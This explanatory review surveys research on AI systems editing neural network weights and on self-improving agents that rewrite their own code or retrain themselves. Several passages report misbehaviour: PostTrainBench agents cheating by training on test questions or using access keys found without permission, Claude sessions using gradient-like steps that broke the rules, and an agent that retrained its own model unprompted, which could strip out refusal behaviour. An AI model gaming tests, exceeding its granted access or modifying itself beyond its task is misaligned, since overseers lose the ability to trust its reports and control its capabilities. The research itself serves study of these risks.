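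Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. Researchers usually get this vector by subtracting the average internal vector for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) reports that such vectors often capture accidental features of the texts, and that prompting or fine-tuning often works better than steering.

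People have also built whole networks without training. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists a 2023 method that compiles programs into transformers and a 2025 method that constructs feedforward networks that store facts. A network can therefore have an ability without being trained for it, but in both cases a person had to supply the method. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model decides what to change and calculates the new values.

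### How GPT-6 Astra edited a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights, by changing 0.016% of them. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of text, but it couldn't compute gradients.

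The small model often got stuck repeating the same few lines until it ran out of tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra dealt with this:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran all eight through the model and recorded the internal vectors at one layer. The average for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones, scaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" u.
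3. It edited the last feedforward matrix in two layers so that their outputs would push the internal vector away from u.

The basic edit is

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

where α sets its strength. In the small example, let u = (1, 0) and α = 1. Then uuᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so uuᵀW = [[2, 1], [0, 0]] and

W′ = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

The input (1, 1) used to produce (3, 3) and now produces (0, 3). The part of the output along u has disappeared, and the rest is unchanged. With α = 6, the first row becomes (−10, −5), so the same input produces (−15, 3). The part along u is now five times its original size and points in the opposite direction.

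Astra found a good strength by trial and error, testing each version on a new batch of practice problems:

| Strength (α) | Columns edited in each layer | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | About 9% |
| 1 | All 3,584 | 33% |
| 2 | All 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | All 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

Astra chose the last version. Each column holds 1,024 weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. A control edit that used a random direction instead of u reached only 12.5%, so the choice of u mattered.

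### An obstacle removed

After the edit, the share of the model's MATH-500 answers that finished within the limit of 32,768 tokens rose from 7% to 67%, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The increase in finished answers is enough to explain the whole gain in correct ones. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, presumably because looping had spoiled those answers too.

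Takehi and colleagues' control supports this explanation. Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, scored 6.8% on mathematics before Astra's edits and at most 7.7% afterwards. Maier (2026) concludes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability, and notes that Takehi and colleagues acknowledge this. Changing a setting may have much the same effect as the edit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44% to 52% with its long "thinking" mode off, the default setting.

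Critics also questioned how new the technique was. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is mathematically a form of activation steering. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the edit adds some amount of u to the layer's output, depending on the current input. The paper also points out that Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible problem.

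In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) instead complains that the original report mixes two techniques. Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to do the analysis. Astra's success at naming the game a tiny network plays is therefore little evidence that it understood Qwen's weights in the same way.

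Barry found that much of Astra's search wasn't necessary. Astra spent about eight hours choosing the columns and strengths. Barry treated the choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to push looping text away from u while barely affecting productive text. Solving it took a few minutes and gave an edit one eighth the size of Astra's. Even when Barry found the loop direction with a simple repetition detector instead of Astra's texts, the edited model scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

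Astra's search is also unreliable. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra edit the same model for mathematics three times, starting afresh each time. The gains on MATH-500 were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The largest gain came from changing 1,023 weights and the smallest from changing about a million. In six of 16 searches across various tasks, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. A larger model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, and Astra's best candidate edit lowered this to 97.35%.

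These differences between searches are consistent with a warning in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that a search may find an edit that improves a benchmark without any understanding of the weights.

### Networks written from scratch

Takehi and colleagues' smaller experiments come closer to creating abilities. Astra wrote networks from scratch, without running them, to play simplified versions of three Atari games. Its *Breakout* network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. In *Asterix*, Astra's network nearly matched the trained one, and in *Seaquest* it scored about 60% as much. In another experiment, a network that controlled a simulated car failed all 256 attempts at a jump that required backing up first. After Astra changed 3.5% of the network's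 weights in a single edit, the network succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

Maier describes the game networks as compiled programs. For *Breakout*, Astra devised a strategy of calculating where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, then translated it into weights. The networks could do something new, but the strategy came from Astra, which could also have written it as ordinary code. Code is also the easier form. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models could express a game strategy in code earlier than in weights.

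Writing the weights of a small network from scratch is easier than adding a skill to a large trained one. The new network has no existing abilities to damage, and its designer knows what every weight does. A language model represents words, facts and formats in overlapping patterns, which anyone editing its weights first has to decipher.

### Edits that changed writing but not reading

Hennara and colleagues looked for new abilities in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that accepts images as well as text and has several weaknesses. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve it on six visual tasks. Claude worked on each task twice, once with a smaller budget of batches and once with a larger one, for twelve sessions in all. A separate computer held the final test questions.

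The table gives most of the results. An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the length of the correct text, so it can exceed 1 if the model writes far too much.

| Task and measure | Unedited | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| English documents, character errors | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| English handwriting, word errors | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| English handwriting, character errors | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
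| Arabic handwriting, character errors | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Arabic financial tables, character errors | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Maths questions about pictures (MathVision), right answers | 24.8% | 19.9% | 17.1% |

The large drop in word errors for English handwriting came from a trivial change in spacing. The reference transcriptions put a space before each punctuation mark, as in "record , anyway .", and Claude's edit made the model do the same. The scoring program counts a mark with spaces around it as a separate word, so word errors fell by about 40% while character errors hardly changed. On the practice data, a one-line program that added the spaces raised the score more than the edit did.

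The improvement on English documents also came mainly from correcting the output format. The unedited model often began its answer with a marker for web-page code, which led it to use the wrong layout. It read the page fairly well when it started in the right format, so Claude adjusted the probabilities of the first token. Results on Arabic documents, the sixth task, were mixed.

Arabic handwriting was the clearest test of a missing skill, because the model could barely read the script. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the chance of the right token only from 26.9% to 30%. The edit that worked made the model more consistent in writing what it already partly recognised. The only edit to the connector between the image encoder and the language model made results worse at every level of difficulty. Hennara and colleagues note that gradient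 training teaches small models of this kind to read Arabic, so the model's size probably wasn't the obstacle.

The mathematics result had a different cause. The software cut off each reply after 256 tokens, and about two thirds of the unedited model's practice replies reached that limit. Finished replies were right 67% to 75% of the time, compared with only 4% to 7% for cut-off replies. Claude therefore wrote an edit that made replies shorter. This raised the practice score by about four percentage points, but the final test had harder questions that needed the missing reasoning. At the larger budget, right answers fell from 61 to 42 out of 246. The misleading practice score explains this failure better than weight editing does, since gradient training on the same score could also have rewarded short replies.

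### Exact multiplication from new components

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that an edit can add an ability. Claude Opus 5.5, running as a coding agent, added attention heads and feedforward units to the existing layers of two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 3 1B. The agent almost never changed the original weights.

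Each group of new components usually has a gate, a number that multiplies its output before the layer adds it to the internal vector:

new output = original output + g(x) · added output

The gate g(x) could be max(0, t·x − c), where t·x measures how strongly the vector x indicates the task and c is a threshold. On unrelated text, t·x stays below c, so the gate is exactly zero and the layer produces its original output, which avoids catastrophic forgetting.

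Claude could run the model on 50 batches of up to 512 prompts, but could not use backpropagation or fit any weight to the answers to task examples. For multiplication, it could test the model only on numbers of up to six digits. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the final test problems and success criteria before the official sessions.

Both edited models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits, with 100% accuracy at the lengths Claude had never tested. The unedited Qwen model couldn't do these multiplications even when it wrote out its reasoning, and a LoRA adapter trained with the same budget got at most 2.1% right at these lengths. One of the successful edits added 100 attention heads and 6,252 feedforward units to the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers.

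The comparison with LoRA shows that the edit captured more than a pattern in the short examples. However, Claude already knew how to multiply and only had to express the method as weights, while gradient training had to infer a method from the practice problems.

An earlier series of experiments with addition shows that a model can get a perfect test score and still make errors. All ten edited models added numbers of up to 30 digits correctly in every test, though Claude had run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. But they can fail when a carry has to pass through many columns. In 55,555,555 + 44,444,445, the last column sums to 10 and each of the other seven sums to 9, so the carry passes through all of them. A run of five to eight columns that sum to 9 can cause an error, depending on the model. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five such columns begins at a given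 place only once in 100,000 random cases, and the test was unlikely to include many.

### Reasoning tasks and the conditions for success

Rivadeneira Quintero also tested Claude on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning subtasks. Combining additions for six of the subtasks in one model raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall score from 19.95 to 41.05. An unedited 7-billion-weight model from the same family scored about 35. Gemma's score rose from 10.25 to 32.86.

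Qwen gained 21.10 of the 21.37 points possible from those six subtasks, and its scores on the other 18 didn't change. The edited model also gave the same answers as the original to 15,845 questions from five other tests. The edit added several narrow skills but didn't improve general reasoning.

One of these skills was tracking objects as people swap them, a task much like the room swaps in the discussion of what a fixed network can compute. The unedited Qwen model scored within five points of guessing, even when it was given the algorithm in its prompt or reasoned in writing. The edit raised accuracy to at least 90% on every version of the task that the model had been unable to do, in all five sessions with Qwen and three of five with Gemma. Object tracking therefore counts as a new ability under the test for elicitation set out at the start.

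The evidence is weaker for another subtask, working out who is lying, because Qwen could already do it most of the time by reasoning in writing. Before the edit, its accuracy was 52.0% when it answered immediately and 83.6% with written reasoning. After the edit, it reached 100% in a single pass.

Several conditions made these results possible:

- Claude Opus 5.5 is a far more capable model than the ones it edited.
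- Claude worked from a manual based on earlier development sessions. For multiplication, object tracking and the lying task, the manual described designs that had already worked.
- Every task follows an exact rule that a short program could express.
- Claude added new components, some of which used higher numerical precision than the rest of the model.

The manual doesn't explain all the successes. For two subtasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and deciding whether a walk ends where it began, the manual stated what to compute but gave no algorithm or design. For the walks, Claude built components that convert each instruction into a move or a turn, track the direction, and answer yes if the moves cancel out. The completed edits for both subtasks got every test question right, but three of the ten sessions with Qwen reached the 12-hour limit without a completed edit.

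"Without training" also needs a small qualification. In 21 of 55 sessions, Claude set some design constants by numerical search, and in 13 of those it used gradient-like steps that technically broke the rules. None of these searches used the answers to task examples, so they can't explain how the models learned to multiply.

Some edits also lost accuracy when a question was reworded without changing its meaning. Four of the 45 separate additions had small side effects on other text. The additions resemble a calculator built into the network, which switches on when it detects the right kind of question. An agent with tools could call a calculator instead, but the built-in version needs no external program.

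### Facts, word tasks and rare programming languages

Two broader studies tested more kinds of edit. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) introduced OpenWSP, a benchmark of 152 tasks on small language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. In some tasks, an agent must work out from the weights how someone trained or altered a model. In others, it must make a specific change, such as getting the model to predict "violin" after "ladder" without affecting anything else. In the largest group, it must improve one of the model's skills, which the benchmark then tests with hidden questions. For most skill tasks, agents may use any calculation except gradients, including trying many edits and keeping the best.

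On a scale where 0 is no improvement over the baseline and 100 is perfect, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, and the best open-weight agent scored 7.5. Most agents did worst on the skill tasks. They did better at teaching new facts, where six of the eleven agents closed more than half the gap between the unedited model and a perfect score. Two agents closed more than 90% of the gap in answer set programming, a rarely used type of programming in which people write logical rules and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them.

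The result for answer set programming is promising because the task involves more than arithmetic or formatting. But a higher score alone doesn't show that the ability is new, since the small model might already have been able to write such programs if its prompt had described the language.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) are more negative in another benchmark, *WeightBench*. From 42 tasks, they conclude that leading agents can read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but "cannot yet patch language models". The claim about language models is too general, because the agents in OpenWSP and Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments improved them on some tasks. Claude's manual and freedom to add components probably helped it with the hardest tasks.

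Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested whether editing a model's weights could replace the examples in its prompt. They used six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding 7 to a number. Four leading models each received 16 examples per task and edited the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would do the task without examples in its prompt.

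The editing models often wrote a task vector, an internal vector that examples produce, into a few feedforward units. One set of weights activates such a unit when the prompt has the expected format, and another makes the unit add the vector. The unedited model got 0.3% of answers right without examples and 89.3% with 16 examples in the prompt. After the completed edits, the model got 88.5% to 93.0% right without examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%. When Skianis and Likas also counted unfinished sessions, the editing models' averages were slightly lower, between 80.5% and 92.6%.

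The edits mostly made permanent what a prompt could already elicit, and they were much less flexible than a prompt. When Skianis and Likas changed the prompt to a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of the model edited by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples still got 89%. In a separate test, they told an editor in advance that it would be scored on four wordings. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

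The editors also wrote extra examples from their own knowledge into their code. Skianis and Likas tested this by giving Gemini 4 Argon a description of each task and a list of questions without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that worked perfectly on new numbers, although both edits damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, one of them severely. For antonyms, capitals and translation, it stored the answers one by one. The edited model reproduced those answers but got only 0% to 17% of new questions right, because no general rule connects a country's name to its capital.

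### Which abilities the edits added

The evidence is uneven, but the elicitation test separates several of the cases:

| Ability | Original model with help | Edited model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Takehi and colleagues) | 44% to 52% with thinking mode off | 48.1% | Removed an obstacle |
| Six word and number tasks (Skianis and Likas) | 89.3% with examples | 88.5% to 93.0% in completed sessions | Mostly elicited |
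| Reading Arabic handwriting (Hennara and colleagues) | No comparable test | Still poor | Not added |
| Answer set programming (Moreira and Lumburovska) | No comparable test | Over 90% of the gap closed by two agents | Unclear |
| Tracking swapped objects (Rivadeneira Quintero) | Close to guessing | At least 90% in most sessions | Added |
| Multiplying long numbers (Rivadeneira Quintero) | Fails even with written reasoning | 100% at lengths Claude never ran | Added |

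An edit can therefore give a language model a new ability without training on examples of the task, so retraining is not the only way to add one. The clear cases are all skills that an editor can define exactly, because the editor has to turn the definition into a calculation. Nobody can define exactly how to read Arabic handwriting or recognise a bird's call, and researchers have so far had to use gradient training for such skills.

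In these experiments, Claude could multiply and track objects before it edited Qwen, so the edits transferred skills from a stronger model to a weaker one. The experiments don't show whether a model could write a skill it lacks into its own weights, or into those of an equally capable model that also lacks it.

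## Systems that change their own weights or code

In most of the weight edits described so far, a strong model changed a weaker one, whereas a self-extending system would have to change itself. Researchers have tested four ways for a model to do this: writing its own training data, rewriting the program that runs it as an agent, editing its own weights, and fine-tuning itself. People supplied much of each set-up, and only some of the experiments show one gain building on another.

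### Writing its own training data

Fine-tuning a model on a text can teach it surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on short passages from SQuAD, then asked it about each passage without showing it the text. The model got 33.5% of the answers right, hardly more than the 32.7% it got before fine-tuning. Their method, SEAL, trains the model to turn a passage into better training data:

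1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it.
2. A program fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage from memory, and the program checks its answers against reference answers.
4. The program repeats this with five different lists for each passage, then trains the model to write lists like the most successful one.

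The table gives the share of correct answers after two rounds of this training, each with 50 passages. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
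| Passage and the model's own list, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For single passages, nearly half the improvement came from writing a list at all. The rest came from learning to write a better one.

In another test, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of a rule that transforms a grid. The options included rotating the examples and changing the size of the training steps. After SEAL training, 72.5% of the model's choices led to a right answer, up from 20%. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

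People also supplied SEAL's passages, questions and answers, and training method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any code to update itself, whereas SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt, which would remove the need for reference answers.

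The model's lists improved over two rounds of training, but further rounds helped less and less. When the program updated the model on one passage after another, the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell, another instance of the forgetting problem. The method is also slow, because testing each list requires fine-tuning a model and evaluating it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

### Rewriting its own program

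An agent that can write code can change the program that gives it tools and organises its work, while its model stays frozen. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a system that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead:

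1. A selection program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new version attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The first agent could only run commands and edit files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench is a set of problems from real Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing specific lines instead of whole files, and had started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

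These gains built on one another. In a control experiment where the original agent made every change, so that improved agents never did the editing, progress tapered off quickly. Progress also suffered when the software kept only the latest version instead of an archive, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

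The improvements were in the agents' code, so they also helped other models. The agents had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. People supplied the model, the tasks and the selection program. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Such an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later work because it would need far more computation.

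Later systems changed how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which develops its own tools while working on a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This makes it harder for the agent to improve its score by fitting the tests.

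*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents better evidence for deciding what to change. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at a time. This one also lets an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 24 code changes raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same budget. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, only three tasks fewer.

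Tests on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence of a general improvement. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, the agent code that evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the code from the Huxley-Gödel Machine lowered it from 16.7% to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs, so another run might give a noticeably different result.

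An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code, whereas one that gets better at writing poetry would not. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, people wrote the procedure that produces the changes, and the agent could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem by letting the agent rewrite that procedure. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of which versions had performed well. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then better at producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improved procedure for making changes, not from the code for solving tasks.

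This is the most direct evidence so far that a system can improve its own method of improvement. But the models stayed frozen, and people set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting agents. According to the paper, the results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### A 27-billion-weight model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights. The model could analyse and change them in Python, run itself on up to 20 batches of text, and compare its edited and unedited versions on mathematics problems, but the software blocked gradients. The software tested a proposed edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't access, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

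Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions of this kind and tested the submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. The unedited model got 57.2% of the answers right.

| Session | Decision | Edit | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | Raised a setting that controls forgetting by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | Reversed and enlarged one direction in the last layer's output | 61.3% |
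| 3, 4 and 7 | Withdrew | Kept none, after its own tests | 57.2% (no edit) |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew | Dropped its edit after the final check | 57.2% (no edit) |
| 8 | Submitted | Raised the forgetting setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% |

The improvements of 4.0 points in session 2 and 6.6 points in session 8 are too large to be due to chance. The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions, and two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure also produced no edit.

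Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But the gains didn't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues leave sessions that start from an edited model to future work.

The edit from session 8 probably helped the model finish its answers rather than adding mathematical ability. In an earlier session that limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The final test allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and the edit reduced the share of unfinished answers on it from 33.6% to 26.1%. This drop of 7.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the increase in right answers.

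Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, found that the edited version solved nothing, and eventually withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger, but the evidence is thin. Each smaller model had only one session to edit its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. With the same limit, the 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made its tests faster and let it run more of them.

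In another experiment, the model partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had replaced eight rows of one matrix with very large random numbers, after which the copy solved no problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median, found one in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the matrix in layer 30 would have given 55.0%.

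The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Accuracy on six sets of image questions rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The undamaged model diagnosed the fault, so the damaged model did not repair itself. The result shows that the model can diagnose a fault in a network like itself, though extreme values are easy to spot.

### A small model with lucky edits

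In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's edits to itself can accumulate. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that GPT-6 Astra had edited. Qwen receives a list of its 318 blocks of weights, picks one or two, reads some of their values and statistics, and proposes a simple change, such as multiplying part of a block by a number. A program tests the change on practice questions and keeps it if the model gets more of them right. The edited model then proposes the next change.

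The best model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2%, and the best score on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One edit changed only 16 numbers and raised the MATH-500 score to 24.2%. These are the best results from many runs. In a few runs that Ling and colleagues had chosen in advance, scores rose by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

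The model showed little understanding of its edits. Its explanation for one successful edit was that someone had mistakenly multiplied its weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this. Undoing it would have meant dividing by that number, but the edit multiplied by it. Its explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence copied from an answer to a practice question. When the list followed layer order, 62% of the model's valid edits were in the first layer listed.

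Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. With the blocks listed in random order, the best random search scored 32.8% on GSM8K, while the best self-editing model scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, the model's own edits reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts and reached 13.6% with about 70% more attempts. The highest scores came when the blocks were listed in layer order, but Ling and colleagues did not try random search with that order.

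Random edits can work because the small model has the looping problem described earlier, and anything that breaks the loop can raise the score. In almost every case where an edit corrected an answer, the original model had never finished that answer.

Some gains accumulated. One model's GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 62.2% over eight further rounds. But the continued runs that Ling and colleagues had chosen in advance gained little on GSM8K after the fourth round. Results were about the same on average in another control, where the original model proposed all the edits. So the effects of the edits accumulated in the weights, but the model did not become better at proposing edits. People had also supplied the right answers to the practice questions, which the program needed to decide which edits to keep.

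A model can also add components to itself. The company doubleAI reports in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working as an agent, added a small program to its own network as an extra layer that reads the network's internal vectors. With this layer, the model's accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%.

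### Fine-tuning itself without being told to

In all the experiments above, the researchers set out to make the system improve itself. The AI security company Irregular tested whether an agent would do so as part of ordinary work, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). One open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to add a column with the rating minus 1.09 should become:

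`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application initially got 0% of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions didn't mention training. The agent identified the model as the cause, fine-tuned it, and replaced the original with the fine-tuned version. The same model ran both the application and future copies of the agent.

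Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. The agent's ability also mattered. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they completed the whole update less reliably.

This contradicts the claim that a trained network can gain an ability only if people retrain it. People had supplied the computer, the training tools, the weights and the permission to install a new model, but the agent decided to retrain the model and did so itself. The example is a less clear test of new abilities, because a description of kelp in the prompt might also have taught the model to write it.

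A later repair would start from the weights left by the earlier one, so changes could accumulate, including harmful ones. Irregular found that such retraining could remove a learned refusal behaviour, and that this affected every service and agent using the model.

### How well agents train models

A system that relies on fine-tuning to extend itself needs to be good at fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents fine-tune other, smaller models. An agent gets a base model, a target test, one graphics processor and ten hours to find data, train the model and improve its score. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests, which include mathematics, programming and health questions.

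When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions the models' developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

Newer agents have narrowed the gap. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol trained the base model SmolLM3-3B and raised its average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the SmolLM3 developer's own version. The agent's version did better than the developer's on a test of calling software functions (93.5% against 84.0%) but much worse on Arena-Hard, a test of answering varied user requests (13.6% against 49.2%). Training a model for one well-defined task therefore seems easier for agents than producing a good general assistant.

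Developers can also train models to be better at training models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks from research papers and existing tests. They recorded stronger models working on such tasks, kept 324 good sessions, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on *PostTrainBench* rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%.

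The recordings also show how agents fail. Even leading models sometimes left the end-of-text settings wrong, so the model they trained didn't stop generating text when it should have. Other agents tried one training recipe after another without checking which questions the model got wrong, or failed to submit the finished model in the required format. Gao and colleagues removed such sessions from the training data.

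The agents trained other models rather than themselves, and learned from stronger models. A closed loop would require an agent to train a copy of itself that is better at training the next copy.

### No agent has yet added a data type to itself

No published experiment appears to show an agent building or training an encoder or adapter for a data type that its own model couldn't process. The closest work adapts existing networks to new uses of data they already handle.

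In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote weight edits that let a frozen vision model recognise new kinds of object. With five images of each kind, the edits beat fine-tuning on two of four datasets and matched it on the other two. The advantage disappeared with ten images, and a separate classifier outside the edited part of the network did better on every dataset.

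*CueRator* (Park, Cho and Kong, 2026) used agents to search for better rules for interpreting the output of frozen picture and sound encoders. The average score for recognising events in videos rose from 57.8 to 60.2, and the score for unfamiliar kinds of event rose from 55.8 to 59.9. In both studies, the networks could already process the pictures or sounds.

People still connect new data types to models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), researchers trained an adapter with 50 million weights to join a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text model whose 743 billion weights stayed frozen. Agents already do similar work in *PostTrainBench*, where they find data and train small models, so the best agents could probably attach an existing encoder. Connecting an unfamiliar sensor would be harder because the agent would also have to train the encoder.

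## Whether these limits make self-extending systems implausible

No agent has yet connected a new kind of sensor to its own model. According to the argument against self-extending AI, the design of neural networks makes this impossible. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A trained network has fixed input and output formats.
2. Fixed weights give a network fixed abilities.
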